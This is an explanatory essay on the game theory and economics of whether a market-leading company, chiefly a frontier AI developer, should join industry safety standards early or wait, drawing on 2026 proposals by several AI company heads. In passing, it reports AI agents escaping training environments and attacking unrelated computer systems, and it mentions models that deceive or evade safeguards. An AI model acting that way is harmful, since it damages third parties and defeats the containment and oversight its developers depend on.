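# Should a market leader join industry safety standards or wait?

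## The choice a market leader faces

An industry safety standard is a common rule on how companies design, test or operate products that can hurt people. Nuclear plant operators, airlines, carmakers and chemical firms have written such rules together. Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, are now trying to do the same. Deciding whether to join or wait is hardest for the market leader, the company ahead of its rivals in technology or sales. A common standard may protect it from an accident that ruins the whole industry, but may also reduce its lead over the nearest rival, measured in months of development or market share.

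### Consensus standards, de facto standards and laws

HZN, Croatia's standards institute, publishes the usual international definition of a standard: a document, "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that gives rules or guidelines for common and repeated use. Circular A-119 (OMB, 2020), in which the White House budget office tells US agencies how to use private standards, uses a similar definition. It excludes codes of ethics and rules of personal conduct, so a company's pledge of good intentions does not qualify. The circular also separates performance standards, which state a required result, such as a stopping distance for brakes, from prescriptive standards, which state how to reach it, such as which materials to use. Proving that a company meets a standard is called conformity assessment, and it ranges from outside inspection to the supplier's own declaration.

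Safety rules come about in three main ways. In a consensus safety effort, competitors broadly agree on common rules without being legally required to. The US Office of Management and Budget defines consensus as general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity. It also requires a standards body to be open to interested parties, keep any single interest from dominating, and hear appeals. A private pact among three or four rivals would probably fail those tests, but it is still a consensus safety effort under the definition above. A de facto standard arises when a strong company adopts a practice and others copy it, without a vote. A law binds every company it covers, including those that opposed it.

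A company that helps draft a voluntary standard may be drafting a future legal duty for itself and its rivals. The Office of Management and Budget directs US agencies to use voluntary consensus standards in their regulations instead of government-written ones, unless that would be unlawful or impractical.

### What joining can require

Members of a standards body usually pay dues. They may also have to share accident reports and test results, let outsiders inspect their work, and hold back a product until it passes. After the Three Mile Island accident, the US nuclear industry created and funded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which evaluates plants and shares the results within the industry (OpenAI, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety*, 2019). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch a standards body by early 2027 that would cover testing before release,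 incident reports and the certification of outside auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Six companies also made a pact with the White House in September 2026 that has independent audits and internal controls at its core (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists what a company may give up to meet a safety standard: money spent on tests and research, product performance (as when a self-driving car has a speed limit), and revenue from products it decides not to build. Delay can also lose the company the advantage of being first, which includes an early claim on scarce hardware, data and talent, and on customers who find it hard to switch. The size of that loss is uncertain, because latecomers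 can copy the front-runner's research and learn from its market. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that in many industries latecomers do better than the pioneer. In those industries, a company loses less by slowing down to meet a standard.

### Four options

A market leader can join early, while the rules are still being drafted and it can help write them. It can wait to decide until it knows what the rules say, what joining costs and who the other members are. Waiting has option value, which is the benefit of putting off a hard-to-reverse choice until more is known. The leader can also act alone, adopting its own safety rules and hoping that customers and rivals make them a de facto standard. Or it can ask for binding law, so that its rivals bear the cost too. It can combine some of these options, for example by following its own rules while it lobbies for a statute.

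A follower faces the same choice with less at stake, because it has no lead to lose and its joining changes little. If a leader with three-quarters of all sales stays out, a standard that every other company obeys covers only a quarter of sales. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race between two companies in which the risk of disaster depends only on the more capable one, so restraint by the company behind does not reduce the risk at all.

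### Two equal companies

Suppose two companies each earn $10 million a year, and each can keep a safety standard or cut corners. Keeping the standard costs $2 million. If only one company keeps it, the other reaches the market sooner and takes 40 percent of the careful company's business, worth $4 million. If one or both cut corners, there is a one-in-ten chance of an accident that scares customers away from both and costs each $40 million, an expected loss of $4 million each. The table gives yearly results in millions of dollars, with company A's first.

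| | B keeps the standard | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the standard | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| A cuts corners | 10, 0 | 6, 6 |

If B keeps the standard, A earns 10 by cutting corners and 8 by keeping it. If B cuts corners, A earns 6 by doing the same and nothing by keeping the standard. A therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies cut corners and earn 6 when both could have earned 8 by keeping the standard. A promise to keep the standard does not help by itself, because each company earns more by breaking it.

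Now double the damage from an accident to $80 million for each company and leave everything else alone.

| | B keeps the standard | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the standard | 8, 8 | −4, 6 |
| A cuts corners | 6, −4 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps the standard, A now does better to keep it too, by 8 to 6. If B cuts corners, A still prefers to cut them, by 2 to −4. A situation in which each company prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will is an assurance game, or stag hunt. What it needs is confidence, and Askell and colleagues give a formula for how much. Let *p* be the probability that the rival cooperates. Cooperating pays when

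*p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b* > *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *d*,

where *a* is the result if both cooperate, *b* if only the rival cheats, *c* if only oneself cheats, and *d* if both do. With 8, −4, 6 and 2 in those places, *p* must exceed 75 percent. That is a demanding level of trust between competitors, even in a game where both want the same outcome.

Outsiders can change the other terms. OpenAI gives the example of the European Union's rule on lead-free solder. Manufacturers that kept using lead could not sell in the EU, so careful manufacturers had little to fear from them, which raises *b*. A company that departs from the USB standard makes a plug that fits almost nothing, which lowers *c*.

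The two games are easy to confuse. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the AI companies' position in July 2026 as one in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but a company that slows alone risks defeat. Both tables fit that description. They differ on what a company would do if it were sure that its rivals would slow, and public statements in favour of slowing do not show which choice it would make.

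Much also depends on how the risk builds up. Suppose each company that cuts corners adds a 5 percent chance of an accident. A company that cuts corners beside a careful rival then faces half the danger it would face if both cut them, because its rival paid for safety. This is free riding, or gaining from others' safety efforts without sharing the cost. If an accident costs $80 million, a company with a careful rival now earns $10 million by cutting corners and $8 million by being careful too, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is easier when one bad company can ruin everyone than when each company's care only reduces the total risk.

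Even companies that all want a standard have to agree on its text. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of AI safety scenarios built on game theory, treats races for capability as a prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt, and standard-setting as a coordination game. In one version of the coordination game, both sides want a common rule but prefer different ones. This can lead to a war of attrition, in which each side endures the harm from delay in the hope that the other gives way first.

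### A leader and a follower

This example uses the smaller accident again, the one for which cutting corners was profitable for both companies, but now the leader earns $15 million a year and the follower earns $5 million. The accident still costs each company four years' earnings. A careful company still loses 40 percent of its business to a careless one, and the standard still costs each company $2 million.

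| | Follower keeps the standard | Follower cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Leader keeps the standard | 13, 3 | 1, 9 |
| Leader cuts corners | 11, −1 | 9, 3 |

The leader's best reply has changed. It has few customers left to win and a large business to lose in an accident, so if the follower keeps the standard, the leader prefers to keep it too, for a payoff of 13 rather than 11. If the follower cuts corners, the leader prefers to do the same, for a payoff of 9 rather than 1. The leader needs to be more than 80 percent sure that the follower will keep the standard before committing to it.

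The follower's choice is simpler, because it gains by cutting corners whatever the leader does. It earns $3 million when both companies keep the standard and the same when neither does. The $2 million cost of meeting the standard takes 40 percent of the follower's earnings but only 13 percent of the leader's, so the follower has some reason to be suspicious when a leader proposes strict rules.

With these numbers, the leader responds to a careful follower by cutting corners if it holds less than 62.5 percent of the market, and by being careful if it holds more. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that cooperation is harder when the front-runners are close, because each has more to gain by defecting. A company with a long lead can support a standard, but it would still lose too much by being the only one to follow it.

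Two things could persuade the follower to join. A penalty of more than $6 million for cutting corners would be enough, if somebody had the power to impose it. The leader could also make a conditional commitment, promising to bear the safety cost only as long as the follower does. If the leader can see what the follower does and respond quickly, the follower can't keep earning $9 million for long by cutting corners. It would then earn $3 million whether it joined or not, so a small concession could persuade it to join.

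Fudenberg and Koh work out what happens when companies can watch and answer each other all the time. In their model two companies set their speed of development at every moment while safety research advances at a steady pace. Disaster ends both companies' profits, and it grows more likely the further the leading company runs ahead of safety. Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a fraction of the companies' top speed, *α* the rate at which a company's own progress raises its profit, and *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Three ranges follow, with the disaster risk expressed as one constant rate:

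- Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), only racing is stable. Both companies earn more by racing than by slowing together, so between themselves they have no dilemma, whatever the danger to everyone else.
- Between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and joint restraint are both stable, much as in the assurance game.
- Above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and a race in which neither company ever slows is not.

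In one example, *g* is 0.5, *α* is 2 and *β* is 1, which puts the two limits at 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. A leader that slows down against a rival that always races earns about 1.5 percent less than if it had raced from the start, and it also loses its lead. When the risk is above the upper limit, even this leader gains from slowing for a while, because its own restraint is enough to hold the risk down as long as it stays ahead. But in the model, the follower races at full speed until it catches up, and only then do both hold back, so the leader has to lose its lead before the two firms restrain themselves together.

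Some evidence suggests that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move of one step and an unsafe move of one and a half steps, which brought a larger immediate gain but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Raising the maximum risk from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference, although the researchers had predicted it would. In a later, exploratory analysis, players chose the unsafe move more often after their opponent had done so and when they were behind. The evidence for copying was stronger, because the effect of race position was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Since a setback affected only the player who took the risk, the experiment does not test how people respond to an accident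 that harms both players.

The case for each of the four options depends on assumptions behind the tables. In the tables, keeping the standard costs the leader $2 million, plus $6 million in lost business if the follower does not keep it. A leader that expects to lose much more of its lead has reason to wait. The tables also treat the danger as gone once both companies keep the standard, so it matters whether joint safety bodies have prevented accidents. They include no limits on what rivals may agree, but competition law restricts what competitors can share, delay or punish together. Nor do they show whether rivals keep joint promises, and a leader that cannot become 80 percent confident that its follower will do so will look harder at acting alone or asking for a law.

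## The case for joining early

In the payoff tables, the leader had one reason to want a common standard, which was that an accident would hurt it more than it would hurt a smaller rival. The tables were based on a fixed standard and didn't include the government. In practice, companies argue over what a standard should require, and a government may impose its own rules if it dislikes theirs. A leader therefore has more reasons to join while the rules are still in draft. The chance to burden its competitors is another reason, and it is why many people distrust the safety standards that leaders support.

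### Writing the rules

Suppose the leader already tests each product for 30 days before release and its rival tests for ten. A rule that requires 30 days of testing would leave the leader's schedule unchanged and delay the rival's releases by 20 days. If the rival drafts the rule, it might instead require companies to test for ten days and publish every result, which could force the leader to reveal its methods. Even if both rules made products equally safe, each company would prefer its own. Members settle these details during drafting, and a company that joins later has to change its processes or stay out.

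The leader's gain from joining depends on what the others would adopt if it stayed out. *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) points out that a company may be comparing a proposed regulation with a rival's alternative rather than with the status quo. A leader that dislikes a draft may therefore still do better by joining and amending it. Its amendments may also become law if a US agency later adopts the standard.

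A standards body that follows the White House budget office's rules on balance and appeals will limit this influence, and rivals can see when a draft resembles the leader's own manual. But the closer the standard comes to what the leader already does, the less it improves the safety of the leader's own products, and if the leader's practice is inadequate, the whole industry may copy it.

### Other companies' accidents

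Customers, insurers and regulators often can't tell a careful company from a careless one, so an accident at one company can damage the whole industry. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators came to believe that an accident at any plant could hurt them all. The harm may even be greatest for a company that did nothing wrong. Barnett and King's *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* cites research on car recalls which found that General Motors, then the largest American carmaker, lost more market value after a recall by Ford or Chrysler than the company making the recall did.

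Barnett and King tested the idea on the US chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed between 3,000 and 10,000 people. The industry's trade association responded with Responsible Care, a safety and environmental programme that all its members had to join. The programme's first codes took effect around 1990. Barnett and King collected 92 other accidents between 1980 and 2000 that injured or killed workers. After each one, they measured how far the share prices of other companies with chemical operations departed from their expected path over the next five days. The sample included 735 companies.

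Before Bhopal, an average accident reduced the value of other companies in the same branch of the chemical industry by about 0.3 percent. The loss rose to about 1.1 percent between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, and was negligible after the program began. At 1.1 percent, a company worth $100 billion would lose $1.1 billion in value from an accident at another company's plant. Other things being equal, accidents at larger companies reduced other companies' value less, so a leader has particular reason to worry about its smaller competitors.

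Barnett and King found that the protection came from a drop in the harm that members' accidents did to other companies. The time since Bhopal had no significant effect of its own, which suggests that investors had not simply begun to forget the disaster. Companies outside the programme gained as much as those inside it, so a small company could free ride by staying out and lose nothing. A leader is less free to stay out, because a programme without the largest company may never start.

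Responsible Care may have protected the industry's reputation without making its plants safer, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants fewer accidents. Earlier studies found that members cut their pollution no faster than non-members. Barnett and King think that plant tours, open communication and quick responses after accidents probably reassured the public, although they did not measure communication directly. A leader that cares mainly about its share price might be satisfied with protecting the industry's reputation.

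### Keeping a stricter law away

In March 1995 six of Wall Street's biggest securities firms agreed to tighten their controls on derivatives sales, hoping to head off legal restrictions. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 1998) begins with cases like this one and models when such a move pays. The companies in the model pollute, but the reasoning applies to safety too. First, the companies decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public then sees what they have done and decides whether to spend money organising and lobbying for a law, while the companies lobby against it. Finally, the companies compete under whatever rules result. Since a campaign is expensive, the public will accept voluntary measures somewhat weaker than the law it could win.

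A simplified example shows how much weaker than the law a voluntary standard can be. Suppose a campaign would win a law worth $10 million to the public and would cost the campaigners $4 million. They would come out $6 million ahead, so a voluntary standard worth slightly more than that to them would remove their reason to campaign. If each $1 million of public benefit cost the industry $1 million, and fighting the law cost it another $2 million, the industry would pay about $6 million for the voluntary standard and $12 million for the law. If the campaign cost only $1 million, the voluntary standard would have to be worth $9 million. If it cost more than $10 million, nobody would campaign and the companies would not need to do anything.

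In the full model, companies can also give up on self-regulation if campaigning becomes cheap enough, because satisfying the public would then cost them more than fighting the law and losing.

Two features of the model favour a joint standard over separate promises. First, the voluntary measures have to be hard to reverse, for example because companies have built them into their equipment. A pledge that companies could drop once the campaign ended would not deter campaigners. Second, each company would like the others to pay for preventing a law, so companies that act separately can forestall one in fewer situations than companies that agree on a common level of voluntary measures. But Maxwell and colleagues assume that all the companies are identical, so their model has no leader with more to lose from a law and does not show how a leader and its followers would divide the cost.

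If lobbying by one side does not much change how effective the other side's lobbying is, industry standards leave both the public and the companies better off than a campaign and a law would, because neither side has to pay for lobbying. Both the standards and the law may still be less strict than would be best for society, because millions of consumers find it harder to organise than a few companies do.

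To test the model, Maxwell and colleagues looked at factory releases of 17 toxic chemicals in US states between 1987 and 1992. Releases fell by 40 percent over the period, although no regulation limited these chemicals. The researchers measured the threat of regulation in each state by membership in two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council. After allowing for the possibility that pollution itself affects membership, they found that one additional member per thousand residents was associated with a fall in releases per dollar of output equal to about 5 percent of the average state's level.

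This is only indirect evidence that companies clean up more when they expect a law. States with many conservationists may also have more customers who prefer clean products. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied a federal programme for voluntary cuts in the same chemicals, list other possible motives, including fewer inspections and protection from boycotts. The figures also cannot show that any state would have passed a law if companies had not acted.

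### Raising rivals' costs

Innes and Sam mention another motive, which Maxwell and colleagues exclude by assuming identical companies and no newcomers. A leader can profit from a standard that raises everybody's costs if its rivals' costs rise more than its own. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, give the example of a mandatory product standard, which may shut out competitors while costing the leader almost nothing. The leader can gain even if its rivals stay in business, because higher costs make them produce less, which lets the leader charge more at once. It does not have to give up profits now in the hope of larger ones later, as a company does when it sells at a loss to drive out rivals.

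In their model a large company sets the price and many small ones follow it. The leader gains if the price it can charge, while selling the same amount as before, rises by more than its own average cost. This happens when

*k* < *m* ÷ (1 + *e* ÷ ((1 − *s*) × *r*)),

where *k* is the increase in the leader's average cost, *m* is the increase in what it costs rivals to make one more unit, and *s* is the leader's market share. The other two terms describe reactions to a 1 percent price rise: *e* is the percentage by which buyers reduce their purchases, and *r* is the percentage by which rivals expand their output.

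For example, a leader sells a million units a year and has 75 percent of the market, with *e* at 0.5 and *r* at 2. A new standard adds $10 to the rivals' cost per unit and $2 to the leader's. The right-hand side of the formula comes to $5, so the leader can raise its price by $5 and keep $3 of it, or $3 million a year. It would still gain if the standard cost it $4 a unit, but not $6. If buyers were more sensitive to price, with *e* at 2, the leader could raise its price by only $2, which would just cover its own extra cost.

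A fixed certification fee does not change the cost of making one more unit, but it raises small companies' average costs the most. Salop and Scheffman note that a large enough increase can make some of these companies leave the market and discourage others from entering.

In the example, the leader earns an extra $3 million whether or not the standard prevents any accidents, and its customers pay for it. The leader's support is therefore weak evidence that the standard makes anyone safer. Critics call this kind of self-serving influence over rules regulatory capture, and it is their main charge against leaders who ask for safety standards.

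The charge does not prove that a particular standard is bad. The model does not include accidents, so it leaves out whatever harm the standard prevents. Salop and Scheffman found in their 1986 paper that, even without counting safety, the overall effect on buyers and companies could be good or bad, partly because production may move from high-cost companies to a low-cost one. A rule can both protect the public and enrich the leader. To find out whether it does, someone other than the leader has to examine what each requirement costs and which accidents it would prevent.

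### What makes AI companies likelier to cooperate

Askell and colleagues think the usual commercial reasons for making a product safe are weaker in AI than in other industries, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. They name five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate, one for each term in their formula: more trust in the rival (*p*), a larger gain when both are careful (*a*), a smaller loss for a careful company whose rival is careless (*b*), a smaller gain for the careless rival (*c*) and a larger loss when nobody is careful (*d*).

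A leader can improve some of these conditions by joining early. It can build trust by publishing what it spends on safety, publicly committing to a high standard and working with rivals on shared tests. In its summary of the paper, OpenAI adds that both trust and the loss of trust can spread from company to company. If so, a leader that stays away from a new standards body may give every other company a reason to leave.

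The five conditions come from the theory of collective action, and Askell and colleagues did not test them on AI companies. Some steps that build trust are also risky for the company that takes them first. A leader that opens its safety work to outsiders shows part of what it is doing to rivals, who may learn from it without slowing down themselves.

### Calls for a common AI standard

On July 14, 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards body for the most capable AI models. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he argues that commercial and geopolitical competition is pushing the technology ahead of anyone's understanding of it. He would base the body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms, is funded by the industry, and is supervised by a federal regulator.

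The body would set thresholds on a set of capability tests, and any model that reached them would count as a frontier model. At first, developers would voluntarily submit these models for review up to 30 days before release. The reviewers would look for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs that the model deceives people or tries to get around its safeguards. Once the review proved reliable, passing it could become a condition of selling a model in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies.

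Hassabis would have the body develop its first tests in consultation with the leading AI companies. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that companies could not tune their models to pass. Companies that join early would therefore have the most influence over the tests, though they would lose some of it, by design, when the body began writing its own. The plan gives companies less reason to join in order to forestall a law, since Hassabis wants the voluntary review to lead to a legal requirement. Early members would get a chance to try out the future law and help correct it.

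Hassabis told Axios that the heads of the other major AI companies agreed with the general direction of his proposed AI watchdog, and that it should ideally be running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both praised the plan in public, according to Axios (*AI godfathers converge on regulations*). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, according to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, three policy specialists, two of them former US government AI officials.

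Altman had already made a similar case to governments. At the G7 summit in June 2026, AI executives and heads of state discussed an international forum for standards, an idea that Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) traces to Altman. In a *Financial Times* article two weeks later, Altman described a US-led forum that would set accepted standards, assess risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules, as SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported. In the payoff tables, the follower gained by cutting corners whatever the leader did. If staying out meant losing access to advanced models and to markets, the follower might no longer gain by cutting corners.

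Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for common standards because AI could soon advance faster than companies' ability to understand and control it. He describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a group of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. The attack did little damage, but Amodei fears that within a year a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He reports similar but less severe incidents at other companies, including Anthropic, and wants every leading developer to act as if the most serious incident had happened to it. He calls on leading AI companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, though he expects some of this coordination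 to be legally difficult without government support.

The companies making these proposals would be subject to the standards and would help write them. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends accepting the companies' offer, provided that governments and civil society help set the standards and that the standards are enforceable.

### Who can afford certification?

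OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff needed for a complicated certification process. Axios notes that startups and open-source developers would find certification much harder, and that critics expect the rules to entrench the largest companies. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic has been accused of regulatory capture for supporting regulation.

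Under Hassabis's plan, only models above the capability thresholds would need a review, so most startups and university researchers would be exempt. The thresholds would change as AI improves, which could keep companies well behind the leaders exempt too. The industry would provide most of the money, and open-source developers would have representatives on the board.

This is a good answer for small developers that stay behind, because they would pay nothing for the reviews while the largest companies bore the cost, which is the reverse of raising rivals' costs. But the body would not supervise some of the companies whose accidents could damage everyone else. An exempt startup with a model just below the threshold could still cause a serious accident.

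The reply is weaker for a startup that catches up, because it would face its first full review just as it became a serious competitor to the companies that helped write the tests. A company able to train such a model can probably afford the review, but a month's delay could cost it more than the fee. Hassabis does not say how the body would divide its costs among members. Charging members based on revenue would be easier on a new competitor than charging them all the same fee, and a leader that supported this would be harder to accuse of using safety to keep others out.

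## The case for waiting

Helping to write a safety standard is most useful when the people drafting it know what makes a product safe. In a young technology they may not know yet, and a company that commits early may spend years meeting the wrong requirements. Membership can show rivals how a market leader works, and a common standard can erase its advantage over them. The leader may also believe that customers and courts already reward safe products, as the head of Meta argued about AI in September 2026.

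### Fixing the wrong test

*Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes two hacks in the summer of 2026 by OpenAI models that had escaped from their training environments. A standard requiring only a review shortly before release could have missed both, because the danger arose earlier. Companies that had built their test teams and audits around such a review would have had to rebuild them. Some would probably have defended the old review because they had already paid for it.

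A company may also have to decide before it knows what it is joining. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, are planning a standards body called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). In September 2026 its planners had not settled how membership would work, or whether SAFA would run tests itself alongside the US government's testing centre, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of a story in The Information.

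Option value puts a price on this uncertainty. Suppose joining costs the leader $30 million, mostly for new test systems. If the standard targets the right dangers, membership brings $100 million in benefits over several years, $20 million of it in the first year. If it targets the wrong ones, membership brings nothing, and leaving costs another $20 million, because the company has to replace its test systems and explain to customers why it dropped the standard. The leader puts the chance of a wrong standard at 40 percent and expects a year's experience to settle the matter. The expected value of joining now, in millions of dollars, is

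0.6 × 100 − 30 − 0.4 × 20 = 22.

A leader that waits will join only if the standard turns out to be right, and it will have missed the first year's benefit. Waiting is therefore worth

0.6 × (80 − 30) = 30.

Joining now would be profitable, but waiting is worth $8 million more. With these costs, waiting is better whenever the chance of a wrong standard is above about 29 percent. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

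| Expected value to the leader, in millions of dollars | Join now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 22 | 30 |
| The year reveals nothing | 22 | 10 |
| A 10 percent chance of a $200 million accident during the year, which a sound standard would prevent | 34 | 30 |
| Joining a year late costs $60 million, because rivals wrote the rules | 22 | 12 |
| The leader's help cuts the chance of a wrong standard to 25 percent | 40 | 30 |

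Waiting a year is worthwhile only if the leader learns something from it. In this example, there must be at least a 60 percent chance that the year will settle the question. A small company can stay out and watch how the members fare. But if the body cannot start without the leader, there will be no members to watch, and the leader may learn little by waiting.

If an accident would cost the leader $200 million, a chance of about 7 percent is enough to reverse the result. That threshold is based only on the leader's own loss, so people outside the company who might get hurt would want it to join at a lower risk.

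Rules that others write while the leader waits can also raise the cost of joining late. Once that cost passes about $43 million, the leader does better to join at once. Its engineers may know more about the product than the other participants do, and if their help brought the chance of a wrong standard below a third, joining now would also be better.

The argument for waiting is strongest when joining is expensive and hard to undo. A company gives up very little by attending the drafting if the fee is small and it can leave without penalty. Some companies attend on those terms to slow the work down.

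### What rivals could learn

SAFA's planners want it to write rules for reporting safety and security incidents and to support outside testing before release. Both could reveal commercial information. A test result shows what a new model can do, and the date a developer submits it for review shows roughly when it will go on sale. An incident report may reveal more, since a company explaining how its agents broke out of a test environment may have to describe how it trained them and what tools they had. If the leader is six months ahead and such reports save its nearest rival two months of work, joining shortens the lead by a third, even if it delays no products.

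An independent staff could read the reports in confidence and tell other members only whether a product had passed. This would protect most secrets, but it would also withhold the details other companies need to avoid the same accident. A performance standard makes secrecy easier because the company doesn't have to reveal its method, but someone still has to see enough of the product to measure the result.

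Companies also differ in how many secrets they could reveal by joining a standard. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-source model that runs on a personal computer (Fortune, 2026). Rivals can study such a model without any help from a standards body. A leader that keeps its models on its own servers has more secrets to lose by joining.

### The pesky little brother

Economists have studied the related question of whether competitors should make their products work together. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, model products that become more valuable as more people use them, such as telephones. If the products are compatible, a customer of either company can reach the users of both. Companies with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would benefit society. Companies with small networks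 or weak reputations tend to want it, sometimes even when it would make society worse off.

A simplified version of the model shows why. A leader has 30,000 existing users and a follower has 6,000. New buyers will pay an extra $1 for every thousand existing users a product lets them reach. The most eager buyer would pay $60 for a product with no users, and the price falls by $1 for every thousand units the two companies together sell. Making the product costs nothing, and each company chooses the most profitable quantity given what the other sells.

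| | Leader sells | Leader's profit | Follower sells | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate products | 38,000 at $38 | $1,444,000 | 14,000 at $14 | $196,000 |
| Compatible products | 32,000 at $32 | $1,024,000 | 32,000 at $32 | $1,024,000 |

Compatibility raises total sales from 52,000 to 64,000 and total profit by about $400,000. But the leader's profit falls by $420,000, because the follower can now offer everything that made the leader's product special. Katz and Shapiro note that a payment between the companies could solve the problem. Here the follower gains $828,000, so it could compensate the leader in full and still gain.

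Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, use the term "pesky little brother" for a follower that wants its product to work with the leader's when the leader doesn't want it to. The leader can resist by enforcing its patents and copyrights, or by changing its technology so often that the follower is always catching up.

These results apply only partly to safety, because a safety standard does not connect the follower's product to the leader's users. It may, however, let the follower benefit from the leader's reputation. If buyers pay extra for the leader's safety record and a certificate makes both products look equally safe, the leader loses that premium. A leader that earns no such premium does not face this loss.

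A leader with a separate telephone network gains when the follower's network fails, but a leader whose rival has a serious accident may lose customers too. In the earlier example of two unequal companies, the leader earned $4 million more when both kept the safety standard than when neither did. If sharing a certificate cost the leader more than $4 million in lost premium, it would prefer no standard. If it cost less, the leader would still want the follower to join, and only the follower had to be persuaded. Research on compatibility therefore gives a leader a good reason to wait only if its customers care a lot about safety records and its rivals' accidents do it little harm.

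### Leaving it to customers and courts

In a post on September 15, 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, answered Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown. He argued that developers have a strong incentive to make their models more aligned with what users intend, because people will not want AI agents that fail to do what they ask. He also said that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). Later that month he told NBC News, "I don't think that we need some kind of industrywide coordination." He said a lab that sees a problem should take the time it needs to fix it, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

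Zuckerberg's evidence was Muse, an AI agent that Meta held back for several months because of safety and security concerns. Meta did not first ask its rivals to do the same. This suggests that a company will sometimes delay a product for safety without a joint promise. However, this is Meta's own account of one product, and customers would have noticed many of its faults themselves.

Customers are a weaker check on harm to other people, because a customer who is happy with an agent has little reason to give it up when it breaks into someone else's computers. One of the OpenAI incidents hit Hugging Face, which had not bought the agents that attacked it. Fortune reported that Anthony Aguirre, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Future of Life Institute, pointed to at least three occasions when AI models, including Meta's own, had hacked other companies.

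Liability is the stronger part of Zuckerberg's argument, because even people who have no dealings with a company can sue it. It can also be expensive: in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay about $18 billion to settle claims by dozens of US states that it had misled consumers about the harm its social media platforms could do to children and teenagers. But the settlement came after young people had used the platforms for years, and a lawsuit that follows a catastrophe would come too late to prevent it.

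A company also cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 percent risk each year of causing $500 billion in damage, the scale of damage that Amodei fears. The expected damage is $5 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1 billion. It would refuse to pay $2 billion for a precaution that removed the risk. Liability works much better for accidents that a company can afford to pay for, provided the victims can prove who caused them.

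If Zuckerberg is right that buyers prefer aligned agents, methods for aligning them are valuable trade secrets, and the leader has more reason to keep those methods out of a shared programme. His argument for acting separately also depends on who acts, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a delay by the follower does not make anyone safer.

Zuckerberg does not oppose every joint commitment. Meta and Nvidia both signed the White House pact at the end of September, and *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea for it to a conversation involving Zuckerberg.

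### Rules for products

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also thinks companies can solve safety problems themselves. He said at a conference on September 15 that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that companies should otherwise "run as fast as they can". He saw no need for new laws or an industry-wide slowdown.

Two days later, at a meeting hosted by King Charles in Scotland, Huang said that governments should regulate products built with AI and leave the underlying technology alone. Healthcare and transport already have their own rules, and lawmakers can add to them when something goes wrong. *Regulate the products* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Huang blamed recent security problems on products released before they were ready, and that he wanted companies to test products in sealed laboratories before release, as makers of cars and aircraft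 engines do.

This is a good argument against a single test for every use of AI. A hospital and a film studio need different safeguards, and their regulators know more about them than a new standards body would. The argument applies less well to the incidents that prompted the debate, because rules for medical devices do not cover a model that attacks another company before anyone has put it into a product. Huang's sealed laboratory would help, but OpenAI's models had escaped from the environments where the company was training them. Someone would have to decide how well sealed a laboratory must be, and a common standard would be a natural place to set that requirement.

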